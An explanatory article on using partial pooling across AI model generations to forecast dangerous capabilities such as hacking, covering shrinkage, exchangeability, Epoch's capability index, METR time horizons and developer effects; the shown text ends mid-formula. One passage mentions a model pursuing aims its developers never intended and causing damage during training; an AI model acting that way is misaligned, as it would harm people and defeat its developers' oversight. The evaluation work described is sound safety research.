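# Partial pooling across model generations when forecasting a new AI system's dangerous capabilities

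## Forecasting a new model from the models before it

Partial pooling across model generations is a statistical method for predicting what a new AI model will be able to do from the test results of earlier models. A generation is one step in a developer's sequence of models, such as a numbered release. Forecasters who use the method assume that the new model will resemble its predecessors to some degree, and they estimate that degree from the past results. The method is much older than modern AI, and statisticians use it for schools, hospitals and baseball players, wherever they have a few observations on each of several related things. Forecasters apply it to dangerous capabilities (abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or assisting with biological weapons) because a developer must plan safeguards and tests for a model before anyone can test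 it, and has only a handful of earlier models to learn from.

Tests of a new model can leave little time to prepare for a dangerous capability. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a few days of internal testing of Astra, a model still in development, had led the company to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, no higher than the level below. It paused the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Such security takes time to build, and a forecast made months earlier that gave the top level a fair chance would have been a reason to start then.

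Instead of forecasting, a developer could assume the worst, as OpenAI has partly done. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* reports that the company was planning as though each new model could reach the lower of its two levels. This policy adds little burden where the developer would want the safeguards anyway. At the top level, however, the safeguards interrupt development, so somebody has to judge whether the chance of a model reaching that level is nearer 2% or 40%. European regulators may soon ask for such judgments too. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal that developers estimate when their future systems may exceed the highest risk tier that any of their existing models has reached.

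### Evaluations, thresholds and the timing of a forecast

A dangerous capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has such a capability. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several types. The least resource-intensive compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill that experts think attackers lack and would need to cause serious harm, such as the laboratory technique a novice would need to make a biological weapon. In a threat simulation, people or models carry out a large part of an attack under safe conditions, and the testers may compare novices who have the model with novices who do not. Forecasts mostly concern benchmark scores, because many models have benchmarks in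 common. This is a weakness, since the Forum concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a benchmark will carry over to real-world ability.

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or government has said it will require stronger safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the practice to a policy the developer Anthropic published in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds, "High" for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for abilities that could open unprecedented ones. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or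 if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model needs them during development too.

These thresholds are defined in words, so a predicted score alone does not settle whether a model will cross one. The thresholds can also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

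A developer can make a forecast at several stages. Before training, staff know only how much computing power they plan to use, what changes they intend to make to the design or the algorithms, and what kinds of input the model will handle. Some developers set a level of computing power below which a model skips the assessment, unless it is specialised, for instance for biological sequences. During training, staff can run tests that need little computing power on a checkpoint, a saved version from partway through the run. One such test measures perplexity, or how well the model predicts the next piece of a text. The Frontier Model Forum warns that extrapolating from an early checkpoint to the finished model is hard, and a benchmark may be uninformative until the developer has fine-tuned the model. Once the model is finished but not yet released, benchmark comparisons take days, and a bottleneck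 assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. The developer then mainly has to forecast what the tests miss, including what users will get out of the model once they have found better prompts and tools.

At each stage, the developer gathers more evidence about the new model and needs to rely less on evidence from earlier models. Partial pooling is a way to calculate how much weight the earlier evidence should still get.

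### Complete, no and partial pooling

A tutorial for the statistical software Stan uses a classic example from the 1970 baseball season. Eighteen players had each batted 45 times, and the task is to predict how often each would get a hit in the rest of the season. Roberto Clemente had the best start, with 18 hits, a rate of 0.400. The eighteen players together had a rate of 0.265.

Under complete pooling, the analyst assumes all the players have the same ability and predicts 0.265 for everyone. Under no pooling, the analyst treats each player as unrelated to the others and relies on that player's own 45 turns, which gives Clemente 0.386 (a mild starting assumption accounts for the small drop from 0.400). Partial pooling allows for differences between players but pulls each estimate toward the group, an effect called shrinkage, and gives Clemente 0.283.

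| | Estimate for Clemente | Typical error, all 18 players |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 0.265 | 0.040 |
| No pooling | 0.386 | 0.064 |
| Partial pooling | 0.283 | 0.039 |
| Rest of the season | 0.346 | |

Partial pooling had a much lower typical error (the root-mean-square difference between each estimate and the player's later hitting rate) than no pooling, but only a slightly lower one than complete pooling. Forty-five turns is a small sample, and most of the early differences between players were luck. Clemente, however, really was exceptional, and partial pooling missed his later rate by 0.063, compared with 0.040 for no pooling. Shrinkage lowers the average error partly by getting outliers wrong, and upward outliers matter most in forecasting dangerous capabilities.

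Ernst (2018), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for Tailoring Metric Thresholds*, compared the same three approaches on 115 software projects, estimating how heavily each project's files depend on one another. The error was 1.099 with complete pooling, 0.630 with no pooling and 0.523 with partial pooling. Here complete pooling did badly, because the projects differed considerably and most had plenty of files of their own. Partial pooling improved most on no pooling in projects with few files. Ernst doesn't describe testing on held-out data, so the figures measure fit more than forecasting accuracy. Still, the two examples together make a fair case for partial pooling, because it did best both times, if narrowly, and an analyst seldom knows beforehand which extreme will do badly.

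In the AI case, models correspond to players and test tasks to turns at bat, so an untested model is like a player who has never batted. No pooling can't produce a forecast for such a model, as the *Bayes Rules!* textbook chapter *Hierarchical Models are Exciting* illustrates with a runner who has yet to enter a race. Complete pooling produces a forecast but assumes no difference between the new model and the common pattern. Partial pooling allows for a difference, so its forecast has a wider range. Another chapter, *(Normal) Hierarchical Models without Predictors*, compares the ranges for artists with and without data, using song popularity ratings from 0 to 100. The range with an 80% chance of containing the next song's rating was 51 to 88 for an artist with 40 songs in the data and 26 to 79 for an artist with none.

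### How much weight the predecessors get

Once the new model has a test result of its own, partial pooling combines it with the prediction from predecessors:

estimate = w × (new model's own test result) + (1 − w) × (prediction from predecessors)

w = v / (v + s²)

Here v is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the prediction from predecessors, and s² is the variance of the test. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. If the two errors are independent and neither source is systematically too high or too low, the variance of the combined estimate is w²s² + (1 − w)²v, and this value of w minimizes it.

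Suppose that results from earlier models predict a score of 50% on a hacking test, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the new model scores 70% on a version of the test whose error has a standard deviation of 5 points. Then v = 100, s² = 25 and w = 0.8, so the estimate is 66%. If the two standard deviations are swapped, w falls to 0.2 and the estimate to 54%. The weight w is higher when predecessors are a poor guide, because a prediction that has often been far off should count for less against a direct measurement. It is lower when the test is noisy, because a surprising score is then more likely to be luck. With no test, w is zero and the forecast is the prediction from predecessors, with its full variance v.

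The larger part of v is usually the between-generation spread, tau, which is the standard deviation of the models' true departures from the common trend. The rest is uncertainty about where the trend lies. Setting tau to zero gives complete pooling, and letting it grow without limit gives no pooling.

The variance s² covers chance variation in the test but not consistent error in one direction, which matters as much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several. The difference came from capability elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and other effort testers use to bring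 out a model's best performance. No choice of w corrects for under-elicitation, and if testers also under-elicited the earlier models, the prediction from those models will be too low as well.

### Exchangeability, and why AI models strain it

Pooling depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that the forecaster cannot predict, from what they know about the models, which will be above the pattern and which below. Formally, shuffling the models' labels does not change the joint probability distribution of their true values.

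The exchangeability assumption is weaker than it sounds. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to it because schools differ from one another. Andrew Gelman, in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), answers that Kempthorne took "exchangeable" to mean "identical". Schools can differ by any amount, and if the analyst knows something that distinguishes them, such as past results, the model can include it as a predictor. Gelman also argues that pooling unrelated things usually does little damage, because they will probably lie far apart, making the estimated spread large and the shrinkage small. This gives some protection against borrowing from irrelevant predecessors, though with five or six models the estimate of the spread is itself unreliable.

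The exchangeability assumption fits AI models less well than it fits schools. A reader commenting on Gelman's post points out that exchangeability ignores the order of results. Suppose two sequences of 24 results each contain twelve successes, but in one the successes are scattered and in the other they are consecutive and followed by nine failures. An analyst who assumes exchangeability must make the same prediction for the next result in both cases. With AI models, order is perhaps the most informative part of the data, because developers build each generation to beat the last. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise (a hacking contest in a prepared system), and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later scored 76%, according to the figures in Briefly. A forecaster would not treat those scores as random draws from the same distribution and call the next model equally likely to score above or below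 their average.

Forecasters usually address this by fitting a trend over time or training compute (the amount of computation used in training) and treating only the departures from it as exchangeable. This accounts for steady improvement, but other problems remain. When developers change their training methods, every later model may depart from the old trend in the same direction. The same few companies also recur in the data. Models from one developer share code, data and staff, so their departures are likely to be correlated, and six models from two developers provide less information than six from six. In either case, the forecaster has less evidence than the number of models suggests and will tend to give too narrow a range. *Bayesian Data Analysis*, a standard textbook quoted in University of Helsinki course notes, states that "ignorance implies exchangeability". AI forecasters often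 know a good deal about what has changed since the last model, so they can't use ignorance of those changes to justify assuming exchangeability.

### Where forecasts come from, and the case against them

A forecaster can predict a new model's capabilities from earlier models in three ways. The first is to fit a hierarchical model, the statistical form of partial pooling, to past results to estimate their common trend and the spread around it. Forecasters often first combine many tests into a latent capability score, which puts models on one scale. The second way is to fit a curve relating earlier models' results to their training compute, then extend it to the compute planned for the new model. The third is to ask experts for probabilities, since experts can take account of a new training method that has no past data.

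Barnett and Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, argue that evaluations cannot support reliable forecasts of dangerous capabilities. They criticise the practice of watching for precursors, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. This practice assumes that precursors exist, that tests can measure them, and that they will appear early enough to leave a safety buffer. They think these assumptions are poorly supported. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so that a model crosses it between one round of tests and the next. The two abilities may also appear together because a third factor causes both. A research breakthrough, or even just a better elicitation method, may produce a leap that nothing in earlier models indicated.

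Their argument is conceptual, and they score no actual forecasts. It also targets a stronger claim than a partial-pooling forecast needs to make. Someone who gives a 15% chance of crossing a threshold has not promised a warning, and a score far outside the predicted range is still useful. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that departures from the historical pattern between generations can justify a closer look, even though nobody can reliably translate them into real-world ability. But the objection does apply to tau, because the forecaster estimates the spread from past generations, and a leap of a kind that none of them made will fall outside the range. Backtests, which forecast already known results using only earlier data, can be used to examine how often this happens.

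The stakes also depend on the type of risk. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that, with misuse, a developer who is surprised after training can still test the model thoroughly and withhold it, provided nobody steals it first. But a model that pursues aims its developers never intended could do damage during training or internal use. Testing the finished model would be too late to prevent that, so the developer would have to rely on checkpoints and evidence from earlier models.

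## Putting model generations on one scale

Before a forecaster can pool results from several generations, the results have to mean roughly the same thing for each model. Raw test scores seldom do, mainly because tests saturate. Once most models score near 100%, the test can't distinguish a good model from a better one. This usually takes one to three years, according to *Interpreting ECI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round the problem. Epoch AI also points out that a bad model and a terrible one can both score 0%. A single test is therefore informative about only a few generations. When it saturates, testers move to a harder one, which the old models may never have taken.

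Scores on the same test can also differ because of how testers ran it. GPT-4 Turbo got much better at exploiting software flaws when it was given better supporting software, and someone who saw only the scores could mistake that gain for a generation's worth of progress. Epoch AI deals with this by taking each model's highest score on a test across settings such as reasoning effort, according to its *Included benchmarks*. That suits a forecaster of dangerous capabilities, who wants to know the most a model can do. It also favours models that testers have tried in many ways, since the best of ten results tends to be higher than the best of two.

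Flaws in the tests also distort comparisons. In the first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the three lower tiers had an error rate of 43%, so a perfect model would have scored 57%. Epoch rescales scores to correct for this, so a raw 40% becomes 70%. It also rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. With four options per question, a raw 40% becomes 20%.

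### Item response theory

Schools have a similar difficulty when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory, the usual solution, treats ability as a hidden quantity and infers it from the results, allowing for how hard each exam was. A number inferred in this way is a latent capability score. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the ECI gives each AI model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then a logistic function of α(C − D):

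expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. As capability rises, the score climbs along an S-shaped curve towards 100%. The slope determines how quickly it climbs. Epoch illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

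| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

For a model with a capability of 150, C − D is 4.6. Multiplying by WeirdML's slope of 0.08 gives 0.368, which the logistic function converts to 59%. Multiplying by ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 gives 0.966, which becomes 72%. The last row follows from the same formula, because going from 20% to 80% always takes 2.77/α capability points. The same improvement, from 140 to 150, adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so a forecaster who pooled raw gains from the two tests would mix different units. ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its difficulty, but saturates sooner.

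The formula lets us compare models that have no test in common. Suppose tests X and Y both have a slope of 0.1. An old model with a capability of 130 scores 50% on X, so X has a difficulty of 130. A middle model scores 73% on X, which puts its capability 10 points higher, at 140. It scores 27% on Y, so Y has a difficulty of 150. If the newest model takes only Y and scores 50%, its capability is 150, which is 20 points above the old model's. This comparison depends on the middle model's scores. If testers elicited it badly on Y, the formula will overestimate Y's difficulty, and with it the capability of the newest model and every later model that takes Y. With dozens of tests and models there are many such links, and Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once.

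Saturation persists on this scale, but it shows up as uncertainty. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the index to estimate how precisely one score locates a model. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. This fivefold widening assumes that scores are equally noisy all along the curve, which is flat near the top. Epoch assumes that the noise shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%, which would make the widening only about 2.3-fold. Under either assumption, a forecaster learns much less from a score of 95% than from a score of 50%.

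### What Epoch's Bayesian model pools

In November 2026 Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian statistical model, which gives a range of plausible values for every quantity. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Emilia Álvarez and Barry, 2026), Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The index covers 59 tests and 264 models. Epoch fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

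The Bayesian model does use partial pooling, but between tests. Epoch assumes that the tests' slopes come from a shared distribution and estimates its width from the data. The fewer results a test has, the more its estimated slope is pulled toward the typical one. Epoch treats the tests' noise levels the same way. These shared distributions are hierarchical priors. A prior is what the analyst assumes before seeing the results, and a hierarchical prior has settings that the analyst estimates along with everything else.

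Epoch does not treat capabilities this way. It gives each model's capability a flat prior, meaning that it regards every value in a very wide range as equally likely beforehand. The estimate does not use release date, developer or training compute. In the previous section's terms, this is no pooling between generations, or an infinite tau. GPT-5's results affect its successor's estimate only indirectly, by helping to establish how hard the tests are. For an untested model, the index has only the flat prior, which is useless as a forecast.

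Flat priors are probably the right choice for a measuring scale, because they let a forecaster treat the scores as measurements and pool between generations separately. If Epoch had built a trend into the capabilities, it would already have pulled surprising models towards that trend. A forecaster who then fitted a hierarchical model to the published scores would shrink them a second time, making real jumps look smaller than they were.

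Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty in Epoch's index because Epoch fixed their scores to set the scale. Testers did not measure them more precisely than they measured other models. Epoch estimates all the models together, so new results can also change the scores of old models. A backtest that uses today's scores for a 2025 model will therefore include information that nobody had in 2025. To avoid this, the forecaster should refit the index using only the results available at the time.

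Perfect scores cause a further difficulty because Epoch's distribution for test scores cannot produce exactly 100%. Epoch therefore replaces them with 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. They could, because the upward pull of a perfect score depends on the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of success to failure) of the replacement value, which are 6.9 for 99.9% but 4.6 for 99%. Epoch limits the effect by including only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. However, models that qualify keep their perfect scores, and strong models tend to have the most.

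### Pooling within an evaluation

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different part of the problem, which is how much to trust one model's results. It presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Test results come in layers, with repeated attempts grouped by question, questions by test, and tests by domain, such as coding. The framework partially pools across these layers, so a low score on one reasoning test slightly lowers the estimate for another.

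In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated success rate was 0.47 for coding (95% interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 for reasoning (0.83 to 0.85). Averaging all the answers together would give about 0.78, because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lay midway between the two domains, with a wide interval. Similarly, if one generation's evaluation contains mostly easy questions and the next one's mostly hard ones, plain averages will differ even if the models are equally able.

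Another example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, and here the framework does pool between AI models. It assumes that their overall abilities come from one distribution, with a prior that puts the spread at around 0.1 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points for a model near 50%. This prior has little effect when there are thousands of answers, but a large one when there are few. If the spread, tau, were fixed at 0.1, twenty answers from a new model with a true rate near 50% would get a weight of only about 5% under the weighting formula in the previous section, and the common average would get the rest. A forecaster who copied these settings to compare generations would largely be assuming that the new model resembles the old ones. The framework also treats the models as an unordered set, so it does not account for one generation following another.

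The most useful lesson of UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary on the institute's website, for dangerous capability tests may be about repeated attempts. The institute ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 multi-step assistant tasks, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. If this held for every task, 1,650 attempts would contain no more information than 165, and an analyst who treated them as independent would report a standard error about a third of the correct size. The institute therefore gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution, and *HiBayES* reports that this statistical model fitted the data better. Since a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, testers with a fixed budget will often do better to add tasks than to repeat them.

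### Time horizons

The other common scale has units that are easier to picture. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the model completes with a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described its fitting procedure in March 2026. Its test suite then had about 230 tasks, from a second to more than 20 hours long, and each model usually attempted each task eight times. METR then fitted this curve:

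success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope. This is the same logistic curve as in the ECI, with ln h in place of capability and ln t in place of difficulty. Epoch infers difficulty from how AI models perform, whereas METR sets it beforehand from how long the tasks take humans. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), which can be far shorter than the 50% horizon. For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes.

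METR fits h and β separately for each model, so time horizons, like ECI scores, involve no pooling between generations. METR also tested how much the results for recent models vary across reasonable analysis choices.

| What changes | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | often a factor of two either way | also uncertain |
| Shape of the curve | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
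| Private tasks only | mostly within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | lower for most recent models |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0–60% | perhaps 20% higher, possibly 0–50% |

Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and was the most sensitive to these choices, because few tasks were long enough to challenge it. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, because a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and moved its 50% point to longer tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to about 7 hours, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks at which the model excelled. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The human times are also rough. METR estimates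 that a fifth of individual attempts miss a task's true length by more than a factor of about three.

METR judged that most of these alternatives stay inside its published confidence intervals, which are very wide. A forecaster should therefore include the intervals when pooling, not only the central figures. Errors that grow with capability are more worrying. Random error in one model's horizon tends to average out over several generations, but if a suite runs out of long tasks, it will most distort the newest models' estimates, which matter most for the next forecast.

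METR tested pooling directly by taking the separate slopes it had been estimating for each model, pulling them towards their average, and predicting results on held-out families of tasks. The predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, so for the slope, complete pooling, which gives every model the same value, beat partial pooling. A forecaster can reasonably share the slope between generations while letting the horizon vary.

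METR has since extended the suite with tasks that would take humans far longer and with more open-ended ones, in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Because the tasks have changed, a horizon from the new suite is not directly comparable with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6. To measure progress since Opus 4.6, a forecaster would need results for it and the new model on the same suite.

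### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as a linear scale, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the ECI. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. The intervals of the ECI, like those of IQ, come from assumptions in the statistical model.

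This objection is correct. If we replace each capability C with K = e^(C/10) and each difficulty D with L = e^(D/10), the expected score becomes K^(10α) / (K^(10α) + L^(10α)), which gives exactly the same predictions for every model on every test. A rise in C from 140 to 150 adds ten points on the old scale but multiplies K by 2.7 on the new one. Because both scales give the same predictions, no test results could show which one has the true intervals.

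Such a change of scale preserves rankings but alters extrapolations. Suppose two successive generations have capabilities of 140 and 150 on the original scale, and a forecaster expects the next step to be as large as the last. An equal step on the original scale puts the next model at 160, while an equal step on the K scale puts it at about 154.9 when converted back to the original scale. For a test with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.21, the forecast is 50% if the forecaster extrapolates on the original scale and 26% on the K scale. The choice of scale also affects tau, because a spread that is constant across generations on one scale will grow or shrink on the other.

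This is less of a problem for forecasters than for people who want to say how much more capable AI has become. With a longer series of generations, forecasters can look for a scale on which past gains were fairly steady, check it with a backtest, and state the forecast as a score on a named test. METR, for example, uses the logarithm of task length, which treats a move from one hour to two as equal to a move from ten hours to twenty. Steady past gains are a reason to prefer a scale, but they don't guarantee that the next gain will be steady too.

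### One number or several

Forecasters who use a single capability score also assume that models which are better at one thing are better at everything. This is roughly true, but the exceptions are large enough to matter. According to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page summarizing Barry's work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On an index built only from software engineering tests, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. In most generations, Claude models have done better at software engineering than their general scores imply, so part of the pattern is specific to the developer, and a forecaster could learn it from earlier models.

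The differences are larger between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on checkable tasks would not have predicted either result.

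*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes separate scales for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-and-answer tests. It estimates that models have passed every group of humans in scientific knowledge, while human experts still lead in fluid intelligence. A single scale for both humans and models could not represent this. But the four-axis version is less stable. In four of ten runs, the fit settled on a second solution, which placed the human groups slightly differently and moved the dates at which models would overtake them by months or sometimes years. Each extra axis also leaves fewer test results for each one, and the analyst has to decide which tests belong to which axis.

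For a dangerous capability, a forecaster would want a scale built from tests close to that capability, such as the separate index Epoch publishes for hacking. There may be few such tests, and they will be noisy. The layered structure of HiBayES suggests a compromise, in which each model has a general score and its score in a particular domain varies around it. The fewer hacking results a model has, the more its hacking score depends on its general score. This is partial pooling between domains, and it means the forecaster doesn't have to choose between one axis and several. This approach will underestimate a model whose training has made it unusually good at hacking, just as shrinkage underestimated Clemente.

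### A checklist for comparable results

No statistical model can fully repair results that testers collected under different conditions. Before pooling generations, a forecaster should check the following.

- Both generations took the same tasks. If a new test has replaced an old one, at least a few models should have taken both, with scores well away from 0% and 100% on each.
- The budget was the same, in attempts per task, running time and computing power. A best-of-ten score is not comparable with a single attempt.
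- Testers put the same effort into capability elicitation. This need not mean identical prompts, because a prompt tuned to the old model may hold back the new one. When better tools appear, testers should rerun the old model with them while it is still available.
- Each score belongs to a named checkpoint, with its release date and settings. Versions of GPT-4o released on different days, for instance, count as different models in the ECI.
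- Someone has flagged the saturated scores. A result of 98% on an old test is better treated as a lower limit on capability than as a measurement of it, and a test on which every recent model scores that high should have little influence on the estimated trend.

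## Choosing which earlier models to borrow from, and how much

Even scores collected under the same conditions come from different models, so a forecaster must decide which models resemble the next one closely enough to use, and how heavily to discount the rest. Medical statisticians have faced nearly the same decision for decades. A clinical trial needs a control group of patients who receive the standard treatment, and earlier trials often contain hundreds of similar patients. If analysts can borrow data from those patients, they can recruit fewer new ones. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) covers such borrowing, and AI forecasters can reuse most of the formulas.

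### Features that make a predecessor relevant

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions for using control patients from an earlier trial. The earlier trial should have used the same standard treatment, been recent with the same entry requirements, measured outcomes in the same way, enrolled similar patients and been run by the same organisation, and there should be no other reason to expect different results. Van Rosmalen, Dejardin and colleagues applied these conditions to leukaemia trials by HOVON, a Dutch-Belgian research group, in *Including historical data in the analysis of clinical trials*. To analyse a trial that began in 2006, they kept the trials from 1995 and 2001 and dropped two older ones because care had since improved. Two of the conditions remained doubtful even though the same organisation had run every trial on the same disease.

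AI models almost never meet Pocock's last condition, because developers build each generation to outperform the previous one. The features below are relevant to how far a new model may depart from the trend of improvement across generations. The base model is the network produced by the first, usually most expensive, stage of training. Developers often train one base model further in several ways and release the results under different names.

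| Feature | Why it matters | What people know before testing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Releases built on one base share most of their knowledge | The developer knows; outsiders often have to guess |
| Developer | Its models share data, code, staff and priorities | Everyone knows |
| Training method | A new method can raise some abilities far more than others | The developer knows the method but not its full effect; outsiders know little |
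| Size class | The small version of a release usually trails the large one | The developer knows; outsiders can often tell from the name or price |
| Tools | Better supporting software can multiply a score | Testers choose the tools for the test; nobody knows what users will build |
| Computing budget at use | Longer reasoning and more attempts raise scores | Testers set the budget for the test; an attacker may spend more |

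The forecaster can partly control tools and budget by specifying them in the forecast ("ten attempts per task, with this software"). The other features are facts about the model, and an outsider who doesn't know them should give a wider range than the developer would. It is probably most useful to know that a release shares its predecessor's base model, because that rules out many ways the two could differ.

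### Developer effects

The developer is the one feature of a new model that everyone knows in advance, and there is evidence that it matters. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models are strong in software engineering but do worse in mathematics than their general scores imply. Epoch AI reported the reverse pattern for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 170 in mathematics, four points above its general score, while its software score was two points below its general score.

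Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* had already found this pattern, although it was not designed to test for it. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of test scores, called components, that capture the most variation between models. The first component captured about half the variation and amounted to general capability. The second gave positive weight to multi-step computer tasks and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The second component was only borderline statistically significant, so the separate software and mathematics scores are the better evidence.

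These effects are modest and can fade. Claude Fable 5.1's software score was three points above its general score, which is equivalent to two or three months of progress, since the best general score has been rising by about 14 points a year. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had mathematics scores within a point of their general scores, a smaller gap than earlier Claude models had. Epoch thinks Anthropic has chosen to concentrate on software. If so, the effect will last only as long as that priority does, and a developer that started training heavily on hacking tasks could reverse its old pattern in one generation.

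Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* puts each domain's scores on a scale that rises at the same overall pace as the general index. A forecaster can therefore carry a developer's gap forward, but can't use these scores to estimate how fast the whole field is improving in that domain. A lead in software engineering also doesn't establish a lead in hacking. The general index contains almost no hacking tests, and Epoch adds 34 of them to compute a separate score.

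### Groups with their own averages

The simplest way to use a feature such as the developer is to sort models into groups and let each group have its own average. For the gap between a model's software score and its general score, this gives

gap of model i = m + eᵢ, where eᵢ ~ N(0, τ²) and m ~ N(0, ω²)

Here m is the developer's average gap, eᵢ is the model's own departure from it, and N(0, τ²) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. ω measures how much developers differ from one another. Suppose ω and τ are both 2 points and a developer's last four models had an average gap of +3. Partial pooling shrinks this average to +2.4, and the forecast for the next model's gap has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. A forecaster who ignored the developer would predict a gap of zero with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Knowing the developer shifts the forecast noticeably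 but narrows it only a little, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about how the new model will depart from the developer's average.

Grouping models by a feature works well when the feature has a few clear categories with several models in each. If a forecaster groups by every feature at once, such as developer, size class and training method, most groups will contain one model or none. It is better to give each feature its own effect and add the effects up, so that the forecast for a large Anthropic model borrows from other large models and from other Anthropic models.

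### Correlation that falls with distance

Groups treat all of a developer's past models as equally relevant, although last year's model is usually a better guide than one from three years ago. One remedy is a random walk, in which each generation starts from where the last one ended:

θ_g = θ_(g−1) + d + ε_g, where ε_g ~ N(0, ω²)

Here θ_g is the capability of generation g, d is the usual gain per generation, and ω is now the standard deviation of the surprises around that gain. Surprises accumulate, so a forecast k generations ahead has a variance of kω², plus the variance from any uncertainty about d and the starting point. If testers have measured the latest model precisely, older models contribute only to the estimates of d and ω.

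A Gaussian process is more flexible. The forecaster fits a trend and assumes that two models' departures from it have a correlation that shrinks with the distance between them, for instance

correlation = e^(−distance / ℓ)

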